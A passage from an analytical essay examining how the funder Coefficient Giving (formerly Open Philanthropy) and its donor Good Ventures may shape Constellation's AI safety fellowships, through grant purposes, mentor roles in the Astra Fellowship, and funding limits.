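A grantmaker can also influence a program before there is an agreement. In Coefficient Giving's *Day in the Life* (2026), the biosecurity grantmaker Chris Bakerlee describes a proposal from ERA, another fellowship program, for a fellowship on AI and biology. Bakerlee tested ERA's assumptions, asked for more information and gave input on the program's structure before making the grant. It isn't known whether anything similar happened with Constellation's fellowships, and a published grant purpose would not show it.

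### Grant purposes and Constellation's own strategies

Open Philanthropy's published grant purposes leave Constellation a lot of freedom. *Constellation — General Support* names no particular activity, and the June 2024 grants cover anything from research to workshops and field-building.

Constellation Institute groups its work under four strategies: mobilization (its word for finding and placing people), incubation, growth and convening. The fellowships named in the grants fit mobilization, and the workshops fit convening. Incubation and growth don't appear in the grant descriptions, but both could count as field-building.

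The grants also allow for a wider range of subjects than Constellation now covers. Open Philanthropy gave risks from transformative technologies as one example of the work its 2023 office grant supported, whereas Constellation now concentrates on AI. Open Philanthropy did not request this narrower focus in the grants' published purposes, though it may have done so elsewhere.

But the funder's focus narrowed too. Asya Bergal, who works on the funder's capacity building team, writes in *The case for AI safety capacity building work* that the team now focuses mostly on AI. Constellation may have followed the funder, the funder may have learned from its grantees, or both may have responded to the same rapid progress in AI. Staff at both organizations know many of the same people and have worked for some of the same employers, so they might well have agreed on this focus without any grants.

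It is just as hard to tell whether the emphasis on careers comes from Open Philanthropy or from Constellation. In 2023 Bergal's team surveyed people who worked on catastrophic risks or were likely to, partly to evaluate its grants. Of the 329 respondents, 60% said that a program or organization the team funded was one of the four main influences on their careers. Constellation advertises how many Astra fellows go on to jobs in AI safety. It may do this because its funder values such results, but applicants and employers value them too.

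In her essay, Bergal also tries more directly to help shape Constellation. She wrote that it was looking for a new chief executive, whom she expected to set its strategic direction, and she offered to call undecided candidates for this and several other jobs. The board still chooses the chief executive, and more candidates would help it choose well. But a grantmaker who speaks to candidates can encourage some more than others, and a candidate may want to know what the main funder hopes the organization will do.

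Bergal also saw potential in Constellation hosting events for policymakers and AI company employees. Constellation now has a Senior Briefings Program, which arranges visits for senior decision-makers to learn about AI risks. She may have encouraged this work, or may have known that Constellation was already planning it.

### Research freedom in the Visiting Fellowship

Visiting Fellows bring their own projects and get no salary from Constellation, so the fellowship gives Coefficient Giving little direct control over their research. It could not use Constellation to stop a fellow's pay if it disliked their conclusions. In its 2025 call for applicants, Constellation said an ideal fellow would already have funding and either a mentor or enough experience to work mostly without one.

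The 2024 fellows whom Constellation describes worked on varied subjects. Sarah Schwettmann of MIT studied ways to automate research into how AI systems work internally. Aishwarya Saxena, a lawyer, examined how liability and insurance could encourage AI developers to act responsibly.

Coefficient Giving may still support some fellows through their employers. Jaime Sevilla, another 2024 fellow, directs Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI. Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on the funder's AI governance and policy team, gives Epoch AI as an example of the research Open Philanthropy funds (*lukeprog's Quick takes*, 2024). When one funder supplies most of a field's grants, a program that prefers applicants with funding will partly reproduce that funder's choices. This matters less for fellows from universities, companies and governments.

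Constellation, and through it the funder, could have the most influence on the fellowships by choosing the fellows and the focus areas. Constellation doesn't seem to publish who reviews applications or how many it accepts. A breakdown of rejected applicants by topic would be more useful than a list of accepted ones, since it could show whether Constellation avoids certain kinds of work.

In 2025 the focus areas included moral patienthood, the question of which beings have interests that matter morally. Good Ventures, Open Philanthropy's main donor, had decided in 2024 not to fund research on whether digital minds might have such interests, and became open to it again only in October 2025. Constellation was therefore inviting fellows to work in an area that included research Good Ventures would not fund. This is some evidence against strong anticipation of the funder's preferences, but listing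 a topic takes little effort, and Constellation may have admitted few people who worked on it. Constellation now describes its research as ranging from alignment and control to governance and risk communication.

Fellows may also change their plans because of the people they meet. Constellation says on its donation page that some researchers have changed direction because of collaborations there, and the fellowship exists partly to make this happen. Constellation decides who works in the office, and this influence on fellows would become a problem if the people there held only a narrow range of views.

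### Coefficient Giving staff as Astra mentors

The funder's employees have a much larger role in the Astra Fellowship. According to Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Strategy and Governance Stream*, most fellows in that stream work on topics related to their mentor's research priorities. The application process includes screening for particular mentors, such as work tests. In the other stream, on machine learning research, host organizations pitch projects to the fellows, according to Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream*. A mentor can therefore affect what a fellow studies and, at least in the strategy stream, who gets in.

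Constellation lists 45 mentors.

| Mentor's organization | Empirical stream | Strategy and governance stream | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Coefficient Giving | 0 | 13 | 13 |
| Redwood Research | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Safe AI Forum | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| AI Futures Project | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| IAPS, an AI policy think tank | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Eight other organizations and one independent mentor | 3 | 9 | 12 |
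| **Total** | **11** | **34** | **45** |

Coefficient Giving supplies 29% of all mentors and 38% of those in strategy and governance. No other organization has more than five.

At least two of these mentors have worked on the team behind Constellation's largest grants. Coefficient Giving's *Asya Bergal* lists Bergal as an associate program officer for capacity building. Claire Zabel ran that team from 2018 to 2024, according to Coefficient Giving's *Claire Zabel*. She may still have been in charge when it recommended the June 2024 grants, depending on when she changed jobs that year.

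Some mentors also look for people to fund. Abbey Chaver told Coefficient Giving that she mostly scouts for "exceptional talent and projects that align with our funding priorities". An Astra fellow could work with Chaver for five months, start an organization and then ask Coefficient Giving for a grant. Chaver would know far more about the fellow than she could learn from a written proposal. But the fellow would have a reason to avoid disagreeing with her, and applicants who had never met her would be at a disadvantage.

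Mentors may meet future colleagues in the same way. One career story in Bergal's essay is about Max, who got to know Ajeya while interning at Redwood and had a job offer from her by the time he graduated. They are almost certainly Max Nadeau, now one of the Coefficient Giving mentors, and Ajeya Cotra, the Open Philanthropy grantmaker on Redwood's board.

Astra's admissions also favor people with existing contacts. Both streams ask for at least two references and encourage applicants to include someone from the Constellation network. This could affect who gets in even if Coefficient Giving's staff had no role.

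The main reply to concerns about the funder's role is that 32 of the 45 mentors work elsewhere. Astra's best-known work, *AI 2027*, also began with someone outside the funder. It grew out of a scenario that Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean started writing with the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo during the first round. Constellation also expects a few strategy fellows to work independently, though it sets a high bar for them.

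Constellation also has a practical reason to use grantmakers as mentors. It wants the strategy stream to produce people who understand what AI safety as a field is missing, and grantmakers spend much of their time on that question. Chaver's first project at Coefficient Giving was to map the security research that AI needed and estimate how many people were working on each part.

The number of mentors is only a rough measure of influence. Constellation doesn't seem to publish how many fellows each mentor takes, so Coefficient Giving's staff could supervise many more or far fewer than 29% of the fellows. Some of the other mentors work for organizations that Coefficient Giving funds. Including the five from Redwood brings the total to 18 of 45 mentors, or 40%.

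### Limits on what Good Ventures will fund

In *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me*, an April 2025 podcast from Aceso Under Glass, Oliver Habryka argues that Dustin Moskovitz became more concerned about his reputation around mid-2023 or early 2024. Habryka says Open Philanthropy could then support only projects that were obviously safe for that reputation, because its staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions. If so, grantees across the field may have a reason to anticipate what Good Ventures wants, and people with unusual ideas might drop them even when Moskovitz would have approved.

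Open Philanthropy declined to record its own episode but sent a written response, which the hosts read at the end. They acknowledged that the podcast was one-sided.

Muehlhauser had answered similar complaints in November 2024. He wrote that it was "fine and normal" for grantees to disagree with Open Philanthropy, and that it had funded hundreds of people who disagreed with basic premises of its work on catastrophic risks. He also wrote that most guesses he had heard about why it rejected particular projects were wrong. Wrong guesses can still lead people to avoid work that the funder would have supported.

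Habryka replied that Open Philanthropy did seem willing to work with its critics, but guessed that Good Ventures was much less so. He thought publicly criticizing Moskovitz could reduce the chance of getting a grant. Muehlhauser confirmed that Good Ventures had said it wasn't the right funder for some kinds of right-of-center AI policy advocacy, but added that Open Philanthropy regularly recommended such work to other donors.

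In comments quoted in the LessWrong discussion of *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me*, Moskovitz argued that "PR risk" was too narrow a term because grants also took up his energy, attention and political influence. He also wrote that he would explain fewer of his decisions because critics used the details to attack him. That may have spared him some arguments, but it left grantees to guess the limits on funding.

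A commenter on TimothyTelleenLawton's post about the podcast thought Moskovitz's main objections were moral, but admitted to knowing little about the dispute. Whatever Moskovitz's motives, a grantee worried about losing money would have reason to be cautious.

None of this is evidence about Constellation in particular. It received its largest grants in June 2024, after the change Habryka describes, so any concern about reputation did not prevent them. Constellation may have been careful to avoid controversy, or Good Ventures may never have considered a shared office for researchers controversial.

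### Public disagreement with the funder

If fellows or hosted organizations openly criticized Coefficient Giving and kept their places, that would be good evidence they are free to disagree. Web searches turn up no clear case of either doing so. In a follow-up to his 2024 post, Muehlhauser shared examples of Open Philanthropy's staff and grantees criticizing leading AI companies. But he had written that such criticism was too rare, so these grantees were doing something he wanted more of.

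The closest examples involve organizations whose staff used Constellation's office in its early years. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that superintelligence would kill everyone, and criticizes people who call this only a worrying possibility. Muehlhauser, giving his personal view, attributed their disagreement mainly to how confident anyone can be about future technology. Yudkowsky was criticizing effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, more than Open Philanthropy's grants.

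According to Habryka, the Alignment Research Center avoided Open Philanthropy's money for a time because of conflicts of interest. The center had accepted a grant in 2022, and Muehlhauser wrote that Open Philanthropy would fund it again if it needed the money. This suggests that an organization could decline Open Philanthropy's money without ending the relationship, though it isn't clear whether the center was still using Constellation's office at the time.

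Most visiting fellows have no particular reason to write about who pays for the office, so their lack of public criticism may have little to do with fear. Even the members who complained to Omega may have stayed anonymous only to avoid an argument with people they saw every day.
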